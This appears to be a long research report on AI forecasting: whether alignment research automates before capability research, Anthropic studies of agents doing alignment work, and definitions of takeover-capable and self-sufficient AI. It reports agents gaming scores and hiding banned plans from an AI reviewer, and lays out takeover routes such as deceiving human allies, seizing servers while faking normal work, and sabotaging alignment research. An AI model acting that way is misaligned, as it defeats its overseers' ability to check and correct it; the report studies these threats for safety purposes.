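The forecaster tried to weigh these considerations by estimating which areas of research would be the first to progress ten times as fast as today. They scored ten areas, five in safety and five in capabilities, from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score means the area should be easier for AI to speed up.

The table gives the average score for each group. The last column shows how much each factor increases or reduces capability research's lead.

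| Factor | What earns a high score | Weight | Safety average | Capability average | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Type of work | Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Data | Many papers and much code to learn from | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| Feedback | Clear signs of success or failure | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
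| Compute | A shortage of labour more than of chips | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Scheming | Little risk of sabotage by misaligned AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Incentive | Companies keen to automate the work | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |

To get an area's final score, the forecaster multiplied each of its seven scores by the factor's weight, added the results and divided by the total weight of 8.6. For interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, the calculation is:

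(1.0 × 7.62 + 1.5 × 4.56 + 0.2 × 4.88 + 2.5 × 3.88 + 2.5 × 7.88 + 0.4 × 2.00 + 0.5 × 3.88) / 8.6 ≈ 5.53

The safety areas average 5.21 and the capability areas 6.45. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, has the highest score of the ten areas (7.35), and alignment theory has the lowest (4.04).

Four of the five capability areas score higher than every safety area. The exception is improving the algorithms for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It scores only 5.37 because progress depends heavily on chips. Although this is only one of the ten areas, it may matter more than its share because the other capability work mostly builds on pre-trained models.

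The result depends mainly on feedback and compute, which the forecaster weighted equally and which almost cancel out. Raising the weight on compute from 2.5 to about 5.4 would erase capability research's lead, and dropping feedback from the model would reduce the gap to 0.08. The other factors matter less. Without the scheming factor, the gap is still 0.94, so the conclusion does not depend on the automated researchers being misaligned. If all seven factors had the same weight, the gap would widen to 2.68.

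So a reader who thinks that chips matter more than twice as much as feedback should expect alignment research to come first. Whether a shortage of chips for experiments would hold back automated capability research is also one of the main open questions about a software intelligence explosion. If it would, an explosion is less likely and alignment research has a better chance of keeping up. If not, capability research would probably speed up and get ahead of alignment research, which is the more dangerous combination.

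Adding the factors also lets a very high score make up for a very low one. Alignment theory gets 10 for compute, because theorists hardly need chips, and 1.38 for feedback. About 72% of its points come from compute. But a million automated theorists would be of little use if nobody could tell which of them was right, so even 4.04 is probably too high a score for alignment theory.

The scores are rough. The forecaster spent about a week on the project and combined personal judgements with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving the personal judgements five-thirds the weight of the models' ratings. The models have probably read much of the same commentary on AI as the forecaster, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. The gap in scores also does not measure time. The forecaster acknowledges that one advance in AI might speed up every area almost at once, in which case the order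 would hardly matter.

One objection is that feedback on capability research will get slower. To test a new model on week-long jobs, researchers may have to wait a week for the results. If the average feedback score for capability research fell from 7.5 to 5 for this reason, the gap would shrink to 0.51. Some areas would be unaffected, since researchers can check whether training has become cheaper without waiting for a model to finish a long job.

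### Why alignment research might keep up

Carlsmith is more optimistic, even though he shares many of these worries. Writing in 2025, he separated research into three kinds according to how people check the results:

- **"Number go up" research** has a clear score to improve. Much capability research is like this, but so is reducing how often a model flatters its users.
- **Normal science** relies on experiments, which researchers have to interpret. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research here, along with parts of capability research.
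- **Conceptual research** can be checked only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include working out how a new kind of AI might become dangerous, or judging whether an overall safety plan makes sense.

This classification depends on how the research can be checked, not on the kind of thinking it requires. Einstein needed new concepts to arrive at relativity, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because other scientists could test its predictions.

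If he is right, much alignment research should be about as easy to automate as biology or physics. It even has some advantages, because a researcher can read every number inside a model, change one and run the model again, which isn't possible with a human brain. Companies will also want to automate other sciences for commercial reasons, and better ways of checking AI-written biology might help with checking AI-written alignment research.

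Carlsmith cautions that lessons from automating fields such as biology may be of limited help in automating alignment research. Companies might automate capability research long before biology, leaving too little time to apply those lessons. A mistake in alignment research could also do far more harm than a failed drug trial.

Conceptual research remains the hardest part, since people have a poor record of settling disputes in fields such as philosophy and politics. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve how people judge arguments. For example, agents could run thousands of trials in which two AI systems argue over a question whose answer the researchers know, and measure how often a human judge picks the right side. A method that worked well in these trials might also help with questions nobody has answered.

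He thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely, but only if they meet several conditions:

- They must be able to check the work, either by examining the research itself or by having good evidence about the system that produced it.
- They must deal with scheming. The systems might turn out not to scheme, or people might detect and prevent it. Failing that, people would have to get honest work out of schemers, which Carlsmith considers very dangerous.
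- They must invest enough data, staff effort and computing power.
- They must have enough time, which may mean holding back capability research.

The last condition limits what automated alignment research can achieve by itself. Carlsmith values this research largely because he doubts that companies and governments will hold back for long, but he also thinks the plan could fail without some restraint.

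Lukas Finnveden argues that people can start using AI for alignment research before they know how to align AI in general. They would need to recognise progress on particular problems and spot dangerous actions, such as an attempt to hack the company's servers. The systems doing the research could also be less capable than people in many ways, which should make them easier to align than a superhuman AI.

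To illustrate how much work such systems might do, he imagines a cautious developer, some months ahead of its rivals, that stops improving its AI when going further would be too dangerous and puts all its systems to work on alignment. Using estimates of the world's AI chips from early 2023, he calculates that the developer could generate about 20 million tokens a second. If 100 tokens were worth one second of a human researcher's time, that would equal roughly 200,000 researchers working around the clock.

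Finnveden admits he more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens. If the true figure were 10,000, the developer would have the equivalent of 2,000 researchers. The total would also fall if people had to supervise the work closely, and theft of the model could eliminate the developer's lead. He finds it frightening to rely on a plan that requires doing all this in a hurry, and would much prefer a collective slowdown.

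Recognising good research may be too hard for Finnveden's argument to hold. If an AI system points out a gap in a safety plan, a researcher can check whether the gap is real. If the system reports that the plan has no gaps, the researcher can't confirm this without searching the whole plan. Human experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so they might disagree about automated alignment research too.

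Another disagreement is about whether AI will be able to do useful alignment research before it can take control. Carlsmith expects that an AI capable of taking control would also be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. On that view, someone will probably have a useful automated alignment researcher before control is lost, and the difficulty is getting it to do the work honestly. A critic might reply that taking control could depend more on cunning and large numbers than on scientific talent, so a million fast-thinking systems skilled at politics might manage it even if they couldn't write a decent research paper.

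### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic has tested whether agents can do alignment research when the results can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a capable model when the only available teacher is a less capable one. The weak teacher stands in for people who have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

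The teacher and student were both small language models, and the student was about eight times as large. In the main task, the student had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Wen and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct answers a training method recovered. For example, a teacher might be right 60% of the time, and the student might be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct answers. A student that learns only from the teacher and reaches 75% has recovered 15 of those 20 percentage points, or 0.75 of the gap.

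Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best of them recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

The comparison favored the agents, which could invent methods while the two researchers tuned old ones. If each researcher worked eight hours a day, the agents also had about seven times as many hours. But a company would consider $18,000 a small amount to spend on a large improvement, and could run many more agents without training anyone.

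The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so they could ignore the teacher. On a coding task, they worked out which AI model had written each solution and which models tended to be right. They also tried different random starting points and kept the luckiest results. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to prevent cheating, and they chose the chatbot task for the main experiment because it was the hardest to cheat on.

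The agents' best method also worked on the mathematics and coding tasks. Another method did well on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they adapted the method badly. A single attempt also can't show whether the agents' other ideas would transfer.

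A more basic limitation is that calculating the score requires correct answers, which Wen and colleagues had and hid from the agents. People supervising an AI much smarter than themselves would often lack these, so they could not calculate how much of the gap a method had recovered. The experiment therefore shows that agents can find a good method when somebody can grade the results, which is the easier part of the problem.

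### Ten faults that agents reduced

In a later, broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, power-seeking, inventing facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. Other copies of Claude then checked the code for rule-breaking and compared it with the paper. If the method passed, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results, so each could build on the others' attempts. They were not allowed to make the model imitate a more capable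 one.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. This stopped agents from fixing one version of a fault while ignoring the others. A method also failed if it significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

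For all ten faults, the agents' top method improved on the original model in a benchmark the agents had not seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods reduced the faults in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which an AI holds simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The agents mitigated these faults but did not eliminate them. In two runs on sycophancy that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the distance to a perfect score. The claim about side effects also needs caution, because the tests covered only three kinds of ability. Anthropic's web version of the study describes the methods as "preserving capability", but the paper uses the weaker phrase "largely preserving".

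Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

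Human guidance did not help the agents either. They did about as well in 30 runs that began with a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. This seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which agents did much better when each began with a different research direction. The two studies used different problems and models, so it is hard to say whether newer agents need less guidance or these faults were easier to work on.

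The experiment most relevant to future AI development used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%.

That is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already received some alignment training. The score also covered only the same ten faults and came from the same kind of audit on which the agent was trying to improve performance. Chen and colleagues caution that the result does not apply directly to alignment as a whole.

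Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI reviewer. None of the attempts produced a method that the researchers reported as a success. However, the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. The main monitor also ran on the same model as the agents, so it might overlook sabotage if that model had hidden aims.

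### Problems that nobody can score

In both studies, people chose the problem and built the test before the agents started, which was a large part of the research. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some faults have no benchmark because they are new or were too rare in weaker models to be worth measuring. A system might pass tests for ten known faults and still have an eleventh that nobody has thought of.

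The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended questions produced poor research, which suggests that the results of the Anthropic studies may not carry over to problems without a score. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on such problems, because people with flawed judgement may miss the errors these systems make. If everyone believes a wrong answer, it could do more harm than having no answer.

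The results weaken the claim that alignment research as a whole will be automated after capability research. Agents can already make progress on alignment problems where results can be scored well, and this ability probably arrives at about the same time as it does for similar capability problems. Automation is more likely to lag in the parts of alignment research that lack such scores, including the conceptual work Carlsmith worries about. The safety of a much more capable system may depend on those parts.

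Slow tests could hold back alignment research even where results can be scored. The agents could test roughly 150 methods for each fault because each took about half an hour to train. Some faults may appear only after an AI agent has worked on a task for days. If each test took five days, five agents would need 150 days to try as many methods. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Capability tests will also take longer as models take on longer jobs, so the outcome depends partly on which kind of feedback slows down more.

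The improvements might not last, either. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers use to make models more capable. If that training brought the faults back, alignment researchers would have to repeat their work for each new model, perhaps every few weeks during rapid progress.

People can influence the order to some extent. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests turning more safety problems into tasks that can be scored and writing detailed research plans for agents to carry out. Better scores would help most where safety research is furthest behind, but they would also give agents more opportunities to cheat.

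The forecaster also suggests that a company could spend a month using each new model only for safety research before using it to improve capabilities. If the model made safety research ten times as fast, that month would produce as much as ten months of work at today's pace. But a company that did this alone would give its rivals a month to catch up each time it built a new model.

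## AI that could seize power and AI that could survive without people

People who can no longer keep pace with AI might still be able to overpower it. Takeover-capable AI would remove that protection. A self-sufficient AI population would remove another protection, AI systems' dependence on people to run power stations and make chips.

Forecasters define both milestones by an outcome instead of a skill. The milestones are therefore closely tied to loss of control but hard to test, because nobody can run a real takeover as an experiment.

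### What makes AI takeover-capable

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, refined his definition of takeover-capable AI in an online exchange with a commenter. In his first version, the AI had to give a motivated user, or itself, more than a 25% chance of taking over if nobody else had powerful AI. The AI might escape and build a stronger successor, help its developers grab power, or work with a hostile government.

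The commenter objected that existing AI might already qualify. If a leading company somehow knew it would never have a rival, it would gain a huge advantage over the rest of the world once it built better AI, so it might well have a 25% chance of seizing power. Nearly all of that chance would come from the assumed lack of rivals rather than from the current AI. The commenter suggested applying the 25% bar only when the AI itself ends up holding the power, which would clearly exclude today's systems.

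Greenblatt replied with a definition that has no percentage. AI is takeover-capable if plausible intervention by human institutions within a few months might no longer prevent a takeover. It could reach this level in either of two ways:

- The AI can take over by itself. A rogue deployment inside OpenAI would not be enough if outsiders could defeat it by forcing the company to tighten its security.
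- A group of people can take over with the AI's help, almost at once, and then resist any attempt to intervene.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a group of people might seize power using AI. People with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to design weapons or to hack the drones and robots an army already owns. They might need only a fraction of the country's forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

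A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. Plotters whom most people oppose can't easily recruit staff to check what the AI is doing, so they would have to trust it just as it was gaining control of weapons.

The commenter then asked what plausible intervention could stop China from taking over if no other country were able to build powerful AI. The commenter argued that China could develop its own supply chains and put its data centres underground, so other countries might only slow it down. Greenblatt answered that delay counts as prevention, and that he wanted to mark the point at which even aggressive intervention by many parties might come too late.

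Counting delay is reasonable because people can use the extra time to prepare, but Greenblatt did not specify how long the delay must be. If a two-week delay were enough, hardly any AI would count as takeover-capable, whereas if only permanent prevention counted, much weaker systems might qualify.

The word "plausible" is also open to wide interpretation. In the invented timeline, recalling the agents would have shut down the electricity grid for two months. The agents were probably takeover-capable if no government would accept such a shutdown, but they were not yet takeover-capable if some government might.

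The commenter also proposed defining the threshold by how much the theft of current models would raise the risk of takeover. The test compares a world where AI companies become secure today with one where thieves take the current models first and the companies then become equally secure. If the theft would at least double the probability of an AI-assisted takeover, the current models have crossed the line. A rise from 4% to 10% would count, but a rise from 8% to 10% would not. Greenblatt found this kind of definition even harder to reason about than his own, but it would be directly useful to someone deciding how heavily to guard a model.

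### Why the world's defences matter

Whether an AI is takeover-capable depends on the defences it would face. Suppose an AI would need six months, after people first noticed something wrong, to secure its own data centres and weapons. It would be takeover-capable if governments needed nine months to find and shut down its servers, but the same model would not be if they could do so within two. A developer therefore can't determine whether a model is takeover-capable by testing the model alone. It would also have to know about other people's software, armies and emergency plans.

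The world could cross this threshold without a new model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Greenblatt described a "sudden robot coup" in which the United States and China each build a vast robot army to compete with the other, and both armies then turn on the people who ordered them. He thinks this would not require very superhuman abilities. In that case, military purchases could matter more than any advance in AI research.

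In the scenario Greenblatt considers most plausible, AI systems sabotage alignment research and mislead people about the results, but otherwise cure diseases, build up industry and do nothing aggressive. People are delighted, keep giving the systems more control, and might never discover the deception.

People can also make a takeover harder by fixing software flaws, keeping weapons under human control and practising the shutdown of data centres. How much these defences would help depends partly on how much an attacker can do with intelligence alone, which Greenblatt calls a big source of disagreement. Very superhuman systems might invent weapons that overwhelm any existing army, but less capable ones would need factories and equipment, which take time to get.

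Every defence would be weaker if people were slow to recognise the danger. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a collection of his forum posts, Greenblatt considered what would happen if AI made AI research ten times as fast within a fairly short time. He expected people close to the industry to know within about six months, while the wider world paid little attention. He wrote that even a six-month delay "could be pretty fatal" because so much could change in that time. A defence that takes three months to organise would not help much if nobody began until six months after the danger appeared.

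### Whether human-level AI would be enough

Many accounts of AI takeover involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argues on his blog Cold Takes that AI of roughly human ability could also defeat humanity because there could be so many copies of it.

He imagines a system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run an enormous number of copies. With round numbers, if training takes 10³⁰ operations and one copy uses 3 × 10²¹ operations a year, the developer could run:

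10³⁰ / (3 × 10²¹) ≈ 330 million copies for a year

Karnofsky's own estimate, based on a report by Cotra, is several hundred million copies. This is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, or find ways to run more copies on each chip, until they numbered in the billions.

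Karnofsky argues that people should worry about a large number of AI systems even if those systems have no bodies. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can act only through the internet.

The obvious response is to switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems, since people could shut down the few places where most of the servers are. So the systems would first need property where they could run safely. He suggests several ways they could get it:

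- They could recruit human allies by deceiving them, threatening them or offering them a good position after the takeover. The allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would have little reason to look.
- They could exploit security flaws to take over a company's servers while faking evidence that they were still doing their normal work.
- They might already operate enough drones and other military equipment to defend some territory.
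- They could make a deal with a government for its protection.

From such a base, AI systems could earn money, build robots and develop weapons, and attack only when they expected to win. Moving slowly on AI would not necessarily make people safer. Karnofsky argues that if people created few AI systems, a single AI that escaped could copy itself with little competition for server space.

He assumes that AI systems have decided to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it, and asks only whether they could succeed.

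Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, enough for roughly 12 million copies of a model to each write ten tokens a second without a break. That is well short of Karnofsky's estimate but already several times the size of the US armed forces. These copies would lack the full range of skills of a good remote worker, as the agents with poor research judgement showed.

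Counting copies as if they were people probably exaggerates their strength in one respect, because copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, so a trick that fools one may fool millions. But copies may cooperate much more easily than millions of strangers would.

### Whether people would get a second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his colleague Nate Soares argue that people must get alignment right on the first AI able to defeat them. Engineers normally learn from failure, for example by examining a crashed aeroplane and designing a better one. With AI, they can learn this way only from systems too weak to defeat people. If their methods fail on a system strong enough to do so, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

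Yudkowsky and Soares think people won't get a second chance, and they are clearly right about a takeover that succeeds. But the ability to win is a matter of degree. A system with a 25% chance of success would probably fail, and its failure might give people a second chance.

Suppose a developer builds five generations of a misaligned model, with a 1%, 3%, 8%, 20% and 45% chance of a successful takeover. If every generation tried, there would be a 99% chance that the first attempt failed and alerted people, and a 71% chance (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.80) that the first four all failed. But if the first four waited, people would get no warning before facing the fifth.

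Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks on the government until they see a chance to act together. A misaligned model may have less reason to wait, because its developer could soon replace it with a successor with different aims. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not wait either, and mounted a large, conspicuous attack that gained them nothing.

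EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* describes a similar split between people who expect to see and fix problems as they arise and people who expect the important ones to stay hidden until control is gone. The more hopeful group often favours gradual deployment. If developers improve AI in small steps, the first system able to seize power will be only slightly more capable than systems people have already used and studied.

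Increasing AI capability in small steps helps less if models learn to hide their aims long before they can take over. Researchers could then catch and study hostile models only while those models were still bad at hiding, but the safety methods they developed would have to work on much more capable models. Releasing fifty intermediate models would not solve this problem if all fifty behaved perfectly under observation.

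The steps might also come quickly. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt said that once AI matched the best human experts at AI research, his median expectation was four or five years' worth of progress in one year. At that rate, people might have only two or three months to study a system that would remain the world's most advanced for a year at the current pace.

Another reply is that rival AI systems would keep one another in check. Companies and governments will have many systems, and a takeover by one would threaten the aims of the rest. Karnofsky agrees that this might stop a single actor. He doesn't think it would help if AI systems in general had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate against humans, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AI compared with that of people.

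Cooperation among rivals might be hard to sustain, though. If ten independent systems were plotting together and each had a 5% chance of informing on the others, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. But if all ten were copies of the same model, their decisions would be closely correlated, and the chance could be close to 5%. Genuine variety among AI systems therefore seems more useful than a large number of them, although an informer would help only if people believed it.

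The objections make a warning more likely but don't guarantee one. Whether people get a second attempt probably depends most on whether early misaligned systems act before they can win. A test is poor evidence about this if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

### What self-sufficiency would require

Cotra prefers a different milestone, which she proposed on Planned Obsolescence in early 2026. She is professionally interested in whether AI could take over the world, but finds takeover confusing to forecast because people disagree about what counts. Greenblatt, for example, calls it a takeover if misaligned AI systems gain resources by mostly illegitimate means, even if many people survive and keep a share. He would not call it a takeover if the same systems ended up with everything through trade.

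Her alternative is a self-sufficient AI population. It consists of AI systems and the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them, and it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She credits Vitalik Buterin with proposing something similar as a working definition of artificial general intelligence.

The systems would have to do a very wide range of physical work:

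| Aim | What AI and robots would have to do alone |
|---|---|
| Stay switched on | Run power stations, repair the grid and maintain the buildings that house the chips |
| Replace worn-out chips | Mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers with lithography machines |
| Make more copies | Run more copies on existing chips, then build new data centres and power sources |
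| Keep growing | Find substitutes for scarce materials and invent new technology |
| Survive shocks | Cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for events such as geomagnetic storms |

The early growth could come from software. The systems might compress themselves into smaller models, so more copies fit on the same chips. Cotra expects these gains to run out eventually, after which growth would need more hardware.

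She thinks AI clearly lacks the necessary abilities today. Those abilities would eventually have to include scientific discovery far beyond anything people have achieved, because an AI population that lived for twenty years on stocks people left behind would not count as surviving "indefinitely".

The self-sufficiency milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. Suppose an AI could operate and repair a power station through robots, but people still do this work at nearly every station. If those people died, the AI might lose its electricity before it could build the robots it needed. Cotra adds that it might still find some creative way to survive.

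She sees the dependence on deployment as an advantage for forecasting, because a forecast about abilities alone would not show important disagreements about how quickly AI will be deployed. For example, she disagrees with someone who expects AI to have all the abilities by 2032 but not to run the mines until 2050. She expects AI companies, chip manufacturers and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because they could then produce more at lower cost. She doubts that regulation, cultural resistance or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. If other suppliers were slow to automate, AI companies could take over their part of the business.

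Her reasoning is most convincing for AI companies and chip designers, which already use AI heavily. It is less convincing for mines and electricity companies, which often face strict safety rules and replace their equipment over decades. A single slow supplier could matter a lot if the others had no substitute for its product.

### Automating the production of AI

Cotra's three levels of automation also apply to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, the companies that equip those factories, power plants and everything else that goes into making and running AI. Adequacy here means that machines could produce at least some output with no people involved. This is close to self-sufficiency but easier to reach, because the output may be too small to replace what wears out.

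For example, suppose AI systems run on a million chips and 20% fail each year. They need 200,000 new chips a year to keep their numbers steady. If people disappeared and the factories still made 50,000, AI production would have reached adequacy, but only 850,000 chips would be working after a year. If output fell in proportion to the number of working chips, the population would slowly die out, with fewer than 200,000 chips left after ten years.

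Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, expects automated research to come first and then make automated production much easier. AI that had overtaken people in research could probably learn new skills, including how to control robots, mine ore and make chips, from far less data than current systems need. Reaching adequacy in production would then mostly require deploying AI widely enough and building enough machines for it to operate.

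This may understate how hard the machines would be to build. Robots need motors, batteries and metal, and the first large batch would have to come from factories that still relied on people. But those factories could be highly productive if AI directed the human workers, so the delay might be short.

Supremacy in production is a much later milestone than bare self-sufficiency. At that stage, people would hinder practically any physical task with a measurable result, from mining ore to launching a spacecraft. Cotra thinks every country would by then depend entirely on an automated military, and that AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to. It would therefore almost certainly be too late to start worrying about takeover.

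### Losing control while AI still needs people

A self-sufficient AI population is easier to define than takeover-capable AI because the definition doesn't depend on which interventions are plausible or how long a delay has to last. Such a population would also leave physical evidence, since nobody can hide an automated chip industry for long. Outsiders could count the robots and the people still working at mines and power stations.

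Cotra expects a time when robots are everywhere and AI does most of the research, but a few people still help here and there. Nobody would be sure whether AI could replace them. Giving them all a month off would be a poor test, because spare parts could keep a factory going for much longer than that.

AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would soon fail too, so a system that wanted to survive would have good reason to wait. This protects people only from AI that wants to survive and judges its own abilities correctly. Other AI could cause human extinction before it was able to survive without people.

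AI also doesn't need to be able to survive without people to take control. Cotra herself thinks AI systems might rule the world securely while people still did essential physical work. An occupying army can keep a country's railways running with local staff, because most of them have families to feed and no safe way to refuse. Likewise, AI could pay, threaten or deceive the technicians it needed. In AI 2027's scenario, as Cotra describes it, a misaligned system manipulates people into providing the infrastructure it later uses to survive without them.

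People have bargaining power over an AI that needs their work, but only if enough of them can strike together. They would have to organise without the AI noticing, and a strike that cut off the AI's electricity might also cut off hospitals and water pumps.

Finnveden, in *All of Lukas Finnveden's Comments + Replies*, suggests that an AI might have to keep some people loyal early in a takeover because its robots couldn't do some physical jobs. Killing large numbers of people then could also provoke more opposition. The AI's dependence on people might therefore keep them alive for a while even after they had lost control.

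An AI that seized control might need a lot of computing power to keep it from people who want it back. In the same collection, one participant considers an AI that tries to monitor everybody and can process 10¹⁶ tokens in six months. That is about 7,000 tokens a day for each of eight billion people, or around 35 minutes of speech. If the AI watched only the 10% of people it considered most important, it could follow nearly six hours of speech a day for each of them. Either way, it would have no computing power left for anything else. The participant thinks the logistics could defeat a weaker AI, though not one with a considerable technological lead.

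An AI might need to watch far fewer people than that, because it could focus on the workers who keep its power and chips available and on anyone who could organise resistance among them.

Takeover-capable AI could therefore arrive years before a self-sufficient AI population, and it matters more for deciding when safeguards must be in place. Cotra warns against waiting for obvious self-sufficiency before acting, but she finds the milestone useful because it suggests what to look for earlier. A misaligned system trying to take over this year would still have to find a way to depend less on people. Investigators could look for agents that acquire computing power nobody assigned them, recruit people to manage property, or take an unexplained interest in robots and electricity supplies.

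## Economic task replacement as a warning sign

Looking for AI agents that gather chips or recruit accomplices requires access to the systems those agents run on, whereas economic statistics are public and governments have collected them for decades. If AI always transformed the economy before it threatened human control, people could rely on output and employment data for some warning.

### Milestones built on economic work

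OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. World output grows by about 3% a year, so it would have to grow by about 30% a year, doubling in under three years instead of 23.

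Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes a slow AI takeoff from a fast one by how world output grows. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before the start of the first one-year doubling. Suppose output is 100 in 2030. In a slow takeoff, it might reach 200 in 2034 and 400 in 2035. In a fast one, it might grow 3% a year to 113 in 2034, then double to 226 in 2035. People in the slow case would have four years of growth at about 19% a year as a warning that something extraordinary was happening.

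In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures takeoff by how long AI would take to go from being able to "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. AI can readily automate a task if doing so would be profitable, organisations could make the switch within a year if they prioritised it, and there are enough chips to run all the copies needed. Davidson also considered measuring takeoff by growth rates, but worried that AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks delayed the effect on output.

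AI that could automate 20% of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson guessed that going from 20% to 100% would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute in training. His best estimate was that this would take three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He thinks AI at the 100% level could very likely disempower humanity if it had that goal, so 20% automation would be a useful warning sign if people could tell when it had been reached.

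| Milestone | What it requires | Does it depend on actual use? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI) | AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No |
| Transformative AI (Cotra) | AI would raise growth tenfold if people used it wherever it paid | No |
| Slow takeoff (Christiano) | World output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one | Yes |
| Start of takeoff (Davidson) | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | No |

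Only Christiano's test can be checked with official statistics. The other three concern what AI is able to do, and economic growth might stay at 3% long after AI had met them if laws or habits kept it out of most workplaces.

### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo argues that gross domestic product (GDP) is a poor guide to when the point of no return will come. AI's abilities would cause both the point of no return and faster growth, since nothing else seems likely to speed up the world economy so much in the near future. But different abilities may cause each, and they may take different amounts of time to do so. Anyone who expects the two dates to coincide has to show that both the abilities and the delays are similar.

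Suppose AI that can do most office work arrives in 2030, but firms take six years to reorganise around it, so growth doesn't speed up until 2036. AI that can outmanoeuvre politicians arrives in 2032 and needs one year to make its position secure. The point of no return then comes in 2033, three years before growth speeds up, even though the AI that can do office work arrived first. If firms needed only two years to reorganise, growth would speed up in 2032 and people would get a year's warning.

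Kokotajlo gives several reasons to think the economic delay will be long. Speeding up the whole economy means designing new products and robots, testing them, building factories and competing with established firms. AI also has to be cheaper than the people it replaces. In one of his scenarios, a human-level AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. Even if that price halved every year, it would take nearly eight years to fall to a worker's wage of $50 an hour.

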